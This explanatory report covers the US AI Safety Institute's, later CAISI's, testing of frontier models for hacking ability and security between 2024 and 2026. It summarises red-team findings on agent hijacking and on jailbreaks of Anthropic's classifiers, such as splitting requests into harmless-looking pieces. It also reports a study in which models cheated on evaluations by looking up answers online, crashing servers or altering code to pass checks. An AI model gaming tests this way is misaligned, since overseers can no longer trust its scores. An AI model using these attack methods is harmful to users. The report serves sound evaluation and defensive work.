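The Center and the NSA shared responsibility for testing AI hacking. The Center would use tasks that it could discuss openly, and the NSA would examine in secret how far a misused model could speed up offensive operations. The memorandum ordered this classified testing about 19 months before the executive order of June 2026. Unlike that order, it required the NSA only to develop the ability to run the tests. The memorandum set no score above which a model would count as dangerous, and companies' participation remained voluntary, even in the classified tests.

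The memorandum also included rules to keep the two programmes connected. Agencies had to share their evaluation results with the Center within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the Center was to tell the developer and pass on recommendations. This made the Center the companies' single point of contact, though its staff would need security clearances to read the NSA's findings. The Center and the Energy Department also had to report on their tests to the president within 270 days, but the same part of the memorandum did not require the NSA to do so.

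The memorandum mentioned a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government" and directed the State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the intelligence agencies to revise their hiring policies, using faster security clearances where appropriate. The list did not include the Commerce Department, where the Center had to find its own staff.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the Center announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop new tests and assess risks together, and to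 carry out red-teaming exercises. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

The taskforce let the Center draw on specialists without hiring them. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory chose an applied research psychologist and the leader of its generative AI programme to represent it (PNNL, 2024). Both already had other duties at the laboratory, so the arrangement worked better for advice and review than for the daily work of building and running tests.

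### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In 2024, the Center and UK AISI jointly tested two models before their release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released 22 October) and OpenAI's o1 (released 5 December). Both models are now long out of date, and their scores are not evidence of what current models can do. The reports are still useful as a record of how the government's first tests worked.

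To test hacking ability, the Center used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional competitions. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the procedure. Software sent the model the task description and a record of everything it had done so far, and the model proposed a command. The software ran the command in an isolated Linux environment, added the output to the record and repeated the process. The model had a command line, a Python interpreter, file-editing tools and Ghidra, a program the NSA developed for analysing machine code. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and an attempt failed if the model had not submitted the flag after 100 messages.

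The table gives the results from both joint tests. "Ten attempts" is the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten tries, and "one attempt" is its average success rate on a single try. For the three older models in the Sonnet test, the ten-attempt figures come from adding up the results for each task.

| Model | Sonnet test, ten attempts | Sonnet test, one attempt | o1 test, ten attempts | o1 test, one attempt |
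|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | – | – | 45% | 34.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% | 26.5% | 35% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 35% | 25.3% | 32.5% | 26.2% |
| o1-preview | 35% | 25.8% | 35% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 19.0% | 27.5% | 21.0% |

In the Sonnet test, with ten attempts at each task, the upgraded model solved 13 tasks and its predecessor solved 14. Weeks later, in the o1 test, the upgraded model ranked higher. Each task was worth 2.5 percentage points and the standard error was about 7.5 points, so neither ranking showed which model was better. US AISI and UK AISI reported that any difference between the upgraded Sonnet and the best of the older models was smaller than the measurement error.

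The formula for repeated attempts does not fit the upgraded Sonnet's average success rate of 26.5%. If the model had had that chance on every task, it would have solved about 95% of them within ten attempts (1 − 0.735¹⁰), but it solved 32.5%. It succeeded every time on eight tasks and never on 27, so repetition could make a difference on only five.

The tasks the model failed were mostly ones that people had found hard. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each task, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. No model in either joint test solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

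UK AISI ran a separate set of 47 tasks, 32 of them private, and sorted them by the skill a human would need to solve them. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 tasks at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with no security training, while its predecessor solved 82%. It solved 36% of the 14 tasks for an "apprentice" with one to three years' experience in security, while its predecessor solved 29%.

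The British testers then helped the model with tasks it had failed, to find out where it got stuck. In one, it found two of three vulnerabilities but made no progress on exploiting the essential one, which involved cryptography, even with extra hints. In another, it could not write a working exploit even after the testers gave it the correct strategy and part of the code. In a third, it found every device on the network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown how far the model got or where it got stuck. The results suggest that in late 2024 a novice with this model would still have needed an expert's help to finish the harder attacks.

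Both teams also tried to defeat the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly known tricks got past the safeguards in most of the Center's tests, as earlier research had found with other models.

### The test of o1

OpenAI's o1 was harder to test because the early version the company supplied often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its answers. The testers rewrote their instructions, added ways to recover from errors and reran the whole set of tests. Without these changes, they would have mistaken those errors for a lack of hacking ability. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

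On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the tasks when given ten attempts at each, ten percentage points more than the best older model. It solved every task the other models solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them did. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three of the ten, and the third only once.

On these 40 tasks, o1 was better at hacking than the other models, but it is less clear that it would have been better on other tasks like them. Compared with each of the two runners-up, it solved four more tasks and failed none that the runner-up solved. If two models were equally good, four such differences would all favour the same model one time in eight (2 × ½⁴). In the British tests, the upgraded Sonnet did better than o1, solving 90% of the non-expert tasks and 46% of the apprentice ones, against o1's 79% and 36%. Sonnet's apprentice score had risen by ten points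 since the previous report, on a set that had shrunk from 14 tasks to 13. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* sensibly concluded that o1 was largely on a par with the older models, except in cryptography.

When the Center halved the upgraded Sonnet's limit to 50 messages in the earlier test, the model's success rate fell by less than one percentage point, which suggested that a higher limit would not have helped much. But o1 kept solving more tasks as it used more messages, after the other models had levelled off, so the limit of 100 may have lowered its score. UK AISI later found this problem with fixed budgets on a larger scale.

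The o1 test was also an early example of the cooperation TRAINS was meant to create. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read the records of what the models did and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were and how the models might perform in real operations.

### How much the tests could establish

In both reports, US AISI and UK AISI called the findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release. They had worked in a limited period and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user could probably get more out of the models. In the first test, they had also tuned their software mainly for the two Sonnet models, which made the comparisons with OpenAI's models less fair.

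The choice of tasks also limited the tests. Cybench was public, so its tasks could have contaminated the models' training data. UK AISI found slightly lower scores on its private tasks than on public ones, which is consistent with some contamination, but there were too few tasks to be sure. Neither team tested whether a model could trick people into giving up passwords, and the Center's tasks did not cover moving through a company's network or avoiding detection.

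The British scale had six levels of skill, and the top two were for attackers with a state's resources. UK AISI had only two tasks at the fourth level, veteran expert, and none above it. Its researchers thought automated tests for the top levels were inherently hard to prepare, because attackers at those levels are so sophisticated and spend so much on their operations.

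## A new name and a narrower mission, January 2025 to March 2026

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order had required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to put this requirement into practice, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the rescission halted the requirement and the rulemaking. Trump had called the requirement overly burdensome and bad for innovation, CIO Dive reported.

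Agencies had already finished much of the other work under the order. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that this work would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced it. But a few days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January. The new order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "global AI dominance". It also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

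The Center's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived because they were voluntary and did not depend on the order. Both companies later renegotiated them to match the Center's new instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The government could no longer require reports from every company above the computing threshold, but it kept access to two companies' models. Access is probably more useful for testing than reports are. But Google and xAI no longer had to report, and they did not announce testing agreements with the Center until May 2026.

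### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In late May 2025 the administration planned to rename the AI Safety Institute the "Center for AI Safety and Leadership". An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), without the word "safety".

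Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is an odd description of the Center, which had never had the power to regulate anyone. It fits the administration's view of President Biden's overall AI policy better than it fits the Center's testing.

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the Center new, more specific instructions. The Center would keep making voluntary agreements and leading unclassified tests, but would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and help resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

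The department did not define "demonstrable". A demonstrable risk is presumably one that a tester can show today, rather than one predicted for future systems. Hacking easily meets that standard, because a model either breaks into the test machine or does not. The list omitted autonomous behaviour, which Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had also assigned to the Center. But the words "such as" meant the list was not exhaustive, and seven months later the Center was asking for advice on agents that pursue misaligned objectives.

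People disagreed about whether the work itself had changed. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The Congressional Research Service also describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety (such as giving models human values) to AI security (such as protecting them from attack).

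The evidence on hacking tests favours Carson. The Center kept its company agreements, its British partner and its testing software. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) to its advisory committee lists four kinds of testing: general abilities, national security risks (hacking, chemistry and biology), Chinese models, and the security of agents. The Center had worked on all of these except Chinese models before its name changed. Carvao's argument is stronger for the Center's other duties. Assessing foreign competitors and opposing foreign regulation serve American industry more directly than the old institute's work did, and they take up the same small staff's time.

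### The Action Plan's tasks

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It gave a reason for testing American models that did not depend on distrust of American companies: the United States leads in AI, so the dangers in its best models are likely to be a preview of what foreign adversaries will have. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, includes these tasks for the Center:

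- lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, together with developers and with agencies that have expertise in hacking and weapons
- look for vulnerabilities and backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, such as the Chinese DeepSeek models it evaluated that September
- build national security evaluations with other agencies and research institutions, and keep them up to date
- help developers protect their AI from hackers and disloyal insiders
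- publish guidance that lets other agencies run their own tests, and hold meetings at least twice a year to share methods
- work with DARPA on making AI systems easier to understand and control and harder to attack
- help organise a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses, including security vulnerabilities
- help the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats to essential services

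The plan also asked CISA to revise its instructions for responding to cyber incidents so that agencies' security chiefs would consult the Center where appropriate. It urged NIST, the Center, the Energy and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies to prioritize hiring leading AI researchers. Biden's memorandum had left the Commerce Department off its hiring list, so this was an improvement for the Center, at least on paper.

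These were "recommended policy actions" without deadlines or funding. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the Center's findings might still prompt other agencies to issue regulations.

### The agent-hijacking study

Three days before Trump rescinded the order, the Center published a study of agent hijacking. Hijacking works because an agent reads its user's instructions and outside material, such as emails, with no clear separation between them.

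CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the experiment. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test suite from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and comes across an attack meant to make it do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the Center had tested for hacking ability a few months earlier. The model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks.

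The Center's staff first spent several days fixing bugs in the suite and adding more serious attacks. In the new attacks, the attacker tried to make the agent run a program from an untrusted source, send out large amounts of the user's data, or write personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with all three.

The testers then worked with UK AISI to devise new attacks against this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker would not need to know much about the agent's environment.

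A company that ran only the standard attacks would have thought this model fairly safe. Developers can train a model to resist well-known attacks, and a fixed test cannot show how it will do against someone who studies it and invents new ones. Finding new attacks takes skilled people, who must repeat the work for each new model.

The Center also measured the effect of repeating attacks. Across five of the attackers' tasks, the average success rate was 57% on a single try and rose to 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, almost all would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so some attacks must have had little or no chance on any try.

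The average also combined attacks of differing severity. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious program often succeeded and could enable many other attacks. A more elaborate task, in which the agent stole and deleted the user's files and then sent a ransom note, succeeded less often but would do far more harm than a stray email. The study covered one model in simulated settings, and the Center left testing defences against hijacking to later work.

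### A contest to find more attacks

The Center later took part in a much larger search for attacks without having to staff it. The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest with $40,000 in prizes. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results. Three Center staff members co-wrote the paper.

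The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was hijacked, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack.

These rates are not directly comparable with the higher 81% in the Center's own study, which was the success rate of one finished attack. The contest counted every failed experiment by every contestant, including beginners. It was also easier than real life in one way, because contestants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Contestants kept succeeding at a steady rate until the end, so they had not run out of attacks that worked.

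Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was less common, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A tester with little time would therefore benefit from collecting attacks that have beaten the most resistant models. The Center helped design the analysis and received the full data. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, with the Center still a partner, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

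### Joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Center used hijacking against a commercial product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account. The Center's staff used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version.

The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find two previously unknown vulnerabilities of the conventional software kind. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities impossible to exploit. After more work, they found that they could get past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with a hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could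 reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

The Center reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It could fix them that quickly partly because it runs the product on its own computers and can change it for every user at once. The one day does not include the time users were exposed before the Center found the flaws.

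The Center and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to detect and block jailbreaks, or attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. They tested the filters on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers got past early versions with misleading notes in the text, and by disguising harmful requests or breaking them into harmless-looking pieces. They also built a system that improved attacks automatically. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses individually, but one jailbreak worked so broadly that the company restructured its safeguards to fix the underlying problem.

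The testers had far more help than a real attacker would. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. They could see how the filters scored each attempt, and they had documents on how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. CyberScoop reported that they also had access to training data. A small team could get much further with this help than by guessing from outside, but the number of flaws they found therefore doesn't measure how easily a criminal would find them.

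### What a small team is worth to a company

The ChatGPT Agent case is the best evidence that a few government testers can help a company with far more staff and money. OpenAI had done its own testing, but the Center still found a serious attack. A specialist in conventional software security might have dismissed the flaws because they mattered only in combination with hijacking, and a language model specialist might never have found them. The Center's team had both kinds of specialist. It also kept working after deciding that the flaws were harmless, which a company in a hurry to release its next product might not have done.

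This evidence is biased, however, because it comes mostly from the companies, which chose what to publish. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short announcement that refers readers to the companies' own posts. Anthropic does not separate the American findings from the British ones, so outsiders cannot tell how many came from the Center. Companies also have little reason to publicise tests that found nothing or flaws they could not fix.

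Even a complete list of findings would not show what the testers had missed. Two teams can estimate the total number of flaws by searching separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%, so its eight flaws are probably about 40% of the total, which would then be 20. Together the teams found 14, so about six would remain. The true number is likely to be higher, since a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other. Neither company has published the figures needed for this calculation.

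OpenAI's other tests showed that ChatGPT Agent still had weaknesses. VentureBeat reported that the agent's score for resisting attacks that tried to make it send out data rose only from 58% to 67% after the company's own red-teaming and repairs. The two flaws the Center found were therefore a small part of the problem, though possibly among the most dangerous.

### Models that cheat on tests

In December 2025 the Center published a study of weaknesses in its own tests. Staff searched old test records for cases in which a model had got the right answer without doing the intended work. They defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it.

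There were too many records for people to read, so AI models did the first search. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how several models separately read each record, along with a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution. Each model gave each suspected case a confidence score from 1 to 10. The Center counted a case if its average score was at least 5, and people then checked every case of successful cheating that it reported. NIST gives the results as minimum figures because the search may have missed some cases.

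| Test | How models cheated | Share of records in which cheating succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag tasks) | Found the flag or a written solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Looked up a later version of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Changed the code to pass the checks without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| The Center's version of CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

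The Center had used Cybench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The search found four cases of models looking up solutions online, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its o3. It found none by GPT-4o or the Claude 3.5 models. On CVE-Bench, some models overwhelmed the server with data, and the automatic marker counted this as a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

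Failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Other evaluators had found bigger effects. According to CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, when the company Scale AI blocked models from a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

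An error of 4.8% from cheating matters because cheating always pushes scores up, so adding more tasks with the same loopholes would not remove it. More tasks would, however, shrink the margin of error that comes from using a small sample. The CVE-Bench results covered only 15 tasks, so a model that solves 40% of them has a margin of about 25 percentage points either way. Cheating also distorts comparisons, because a model that follows the rules scores lower than an equally able one that does not.

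The Center changed its tests as a result. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that programming tests now run offline, while models in hacking tests can still install software and visit a few approved websites. Cutting off the internet would have made the hacking tests less realistic, since human hackers look things up too. The Center also rewrote its instructions. The old CVE-Bench instructions had not required models to use the intended flaw, and a vague ban on looking up information seemed to rule out reading the target's source code, which a real researcher would do. The new instructions allow models to read the code and warn them that crashing the server without using the intended flaw counts as a failure.

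The Center did not try to establish whether the models knew they were breaking the rules. That question does not matter for measuring ability, since the score is wrong either way, but leaving it open makes the study a poor guide to the risk that models will break into systems unprompted.

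## Public tests of Chinese open-weight models, September 2025 to autumn 2026

The Center's assessments of Chinese models are the best public evidence of what its testers can do. Its agreements with American companies do not require anyone to publish results, but in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told it to study China's frontier models and publish evaluations of them as appropriate. The Center published six assessments from September 2025 to September 2026, one with UK AISI. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the Center's publications included no assessment of a later Chinese model.

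### Testing a model without its developer's consent

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the Center tests an open-weight model without the developer's help. Staff downloaded the weights (the trained parameters) from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers the Center controlled. Z.ai, the Beijing company that made the model, could not deny the testers access, see their tasks or change the model during testing.

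Running GLM-5.2 takes a lot of hardware. The model has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The Center ran a compressed version that stores each parameter in one byte, so the parameters alone take up about 750 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips the Center used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least six H200s.

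Testers who run a model themselves can also set it up badly and wrongly conclude that the model is weak. To guard against this, the Center first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics. This check would catch a serious set-up error, but it would not show whether the Center's agent software suited GLM-5.2 as well as it suited American models.

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025

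The first assessment, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025. It compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1.

DeepSeek's models were also less secure than American frontier models. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

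In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. In December it published the hacking scores as percentages of tasks solved, without error bars.

| Model | CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | Cybench (capture-the-flag) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
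| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The Center called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, and Kimi led by almost 14 points on CVE-Bench. However, the Center's version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks in its cheating study, and 14 points on a set of that size is about two tasks.

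The size of the American lead depends heavily on the American model chosen. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight, like the Chinese models, and it beat Kimi on one benchmark and lost to it on the other. The table therefore shows a large gap in late 2025 between the best closed and the best open models, but no clear gap between American and Chinese open models.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

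By the time the Center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, few of Cybench's tasks were still hard for AI models. The Center had built a replacement, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges on a training platform at Arizona State University. CAISI (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini each solved 32%. DeepSeek's figure is partly an estimate because the Center ran the model on only some of the tasks and inferred its results on the rest.

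Each attempt had a budget of one million "weighted" tokens. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each token it reads for the first time counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, new or repeated, adds another 0.02. Repeated reading adds up because an agent rereads its own record at every step. An agent that wrote 500,000 tokens and read 13.5 million, one million of them new, would use exactly the full budget (500,000 + 230,000 + 270,000). Comparing the Center's budget with UK AISI's budgets, which run to 100 million tokens, therefore requires knowing how UK AISI counts repeated reading.

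The headline finding was that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged about eight months behind the American frontier. To get that figure the Center used item response theory, a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The Center estimates all the models' abilities and all the tasks' difficulties together, defining them so that a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task. It measures the lag as how long ago American models reached the Chinese model's level.

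GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

Those scores and the eight-month figure give equal weight to five subjects, only one of which is hacking. The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, although a model can be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, as Mythos Preview was in XBOW's tests.

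DeepSeek's own figures differed from CAISI's, placing V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI attributed the difference to DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks, since V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report, including CTF-Archive-Diamond and two that were not public. CAISI said it had committed to its own set of benchmarks before seeing the results.

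### GLM-5.2 and ExploitBench

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. For this model the Center added a harder hacking test, ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

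A patch shows where the flaw is, so ExploitBench measures how well a model exploits a known flaw, not how well it finds one. Real attackers also study patches, hoping to exploit the flaws before users install the fixes.

It also gives partial credit, for 16 milestones per flaw. The model first has to reach the faulty code and make V8 crash. Later milestones require it to read and overwrite memory it should not be able to access, and then to control which instructions V8 runs. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the share of all 656 milestones (41 × 16) that the model reaches, so a model could score 20% by crashing V8 many times without taking control of it or finishing an exploit.

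CAISI gives these scores, with standard errors. A 95% margin is about twice as wide.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

GLM-5.2 came last on both ExploitBench and the capture-the-flag tasks. The order of the American models is less stable. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were close on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on the capture-the-flag tasks.

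The two columns of errors probably measure different things. For 285 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points at GLM-5.2's score, which matches the Center's figure. ExploitBench has far fewer tasks, yet its errors are much smaller. If Mythos Preview's error of 1.1 points accounted for the choice of flaws, the model's scores on the 41 flaws would have a standard deviation of only 7 points, or about one milestone, which is unlikely. The ExploitBench errors more likely reflect only how much a model's score varies when it repeats the same 41 flaws. If so, they are little help in predicting how it would do on other software.

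The Center judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Across all subjects, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai had published no hacking scores of its own.

The assessment also shows that refusals can depend heavily on wording. Given 30 openly malicious requests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the time, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without stating a criminal purpose. Its safeguards would therefore do little to stop a criminal who described the job as research.

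GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than the DeepSeek models of 2025. The Center tried the best of 31 public attacks in each scenario, and none succeeded. An automated system was more successful with attacks it adapted to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American closed models.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The Center and UK AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, so they tested the model before anyone could download it. They wrote that the "specifics" of how the model was hosted limited them to a selective set of tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

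The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The more important difference was in arbitrary code execution, the last stage, which the leading American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 reached on none.

The true success rate could be above zero despite the result of 0 out of 41. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 8.6%, because a model that succeeded 8.6% of the time would still fail on all 41 flaws about once in 40 tries. The top of that range is far below the American models' 49%, so the result is good evidence of a real gap, at least for flaws in V8.

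The testers also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. On average it reached step 17 of 32. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to 44.5%, so it might take over this network almost half the time or hardly ever. The two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, with intervals of 26% to 88% and 35% to 93%. Kimi K3 is probably less reliable than they are, but ten attempts are too few to show by how much.

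UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately included a path through it. Even so, the single success may matter more to a defender than the average, because a criminal with the weights can try many poorly defended companies and needs only some of the attempts to work.

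Outside testers also found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2, its Chinese predecessor. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 kept track of an attack through several systems and repeated setbacks, whereas GLM-5.2 had often got through the early stages and then stalled. On Irregular's hardest set of tests, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

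### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security checks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people modified or used the model once it released the weights.

This time the developer, Z.ai, published hacking scores. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai listed ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. With the extra four hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 66 more, which suggests that the gap widens on work that takes longer.

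The Center published its own assessment on 17 September. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

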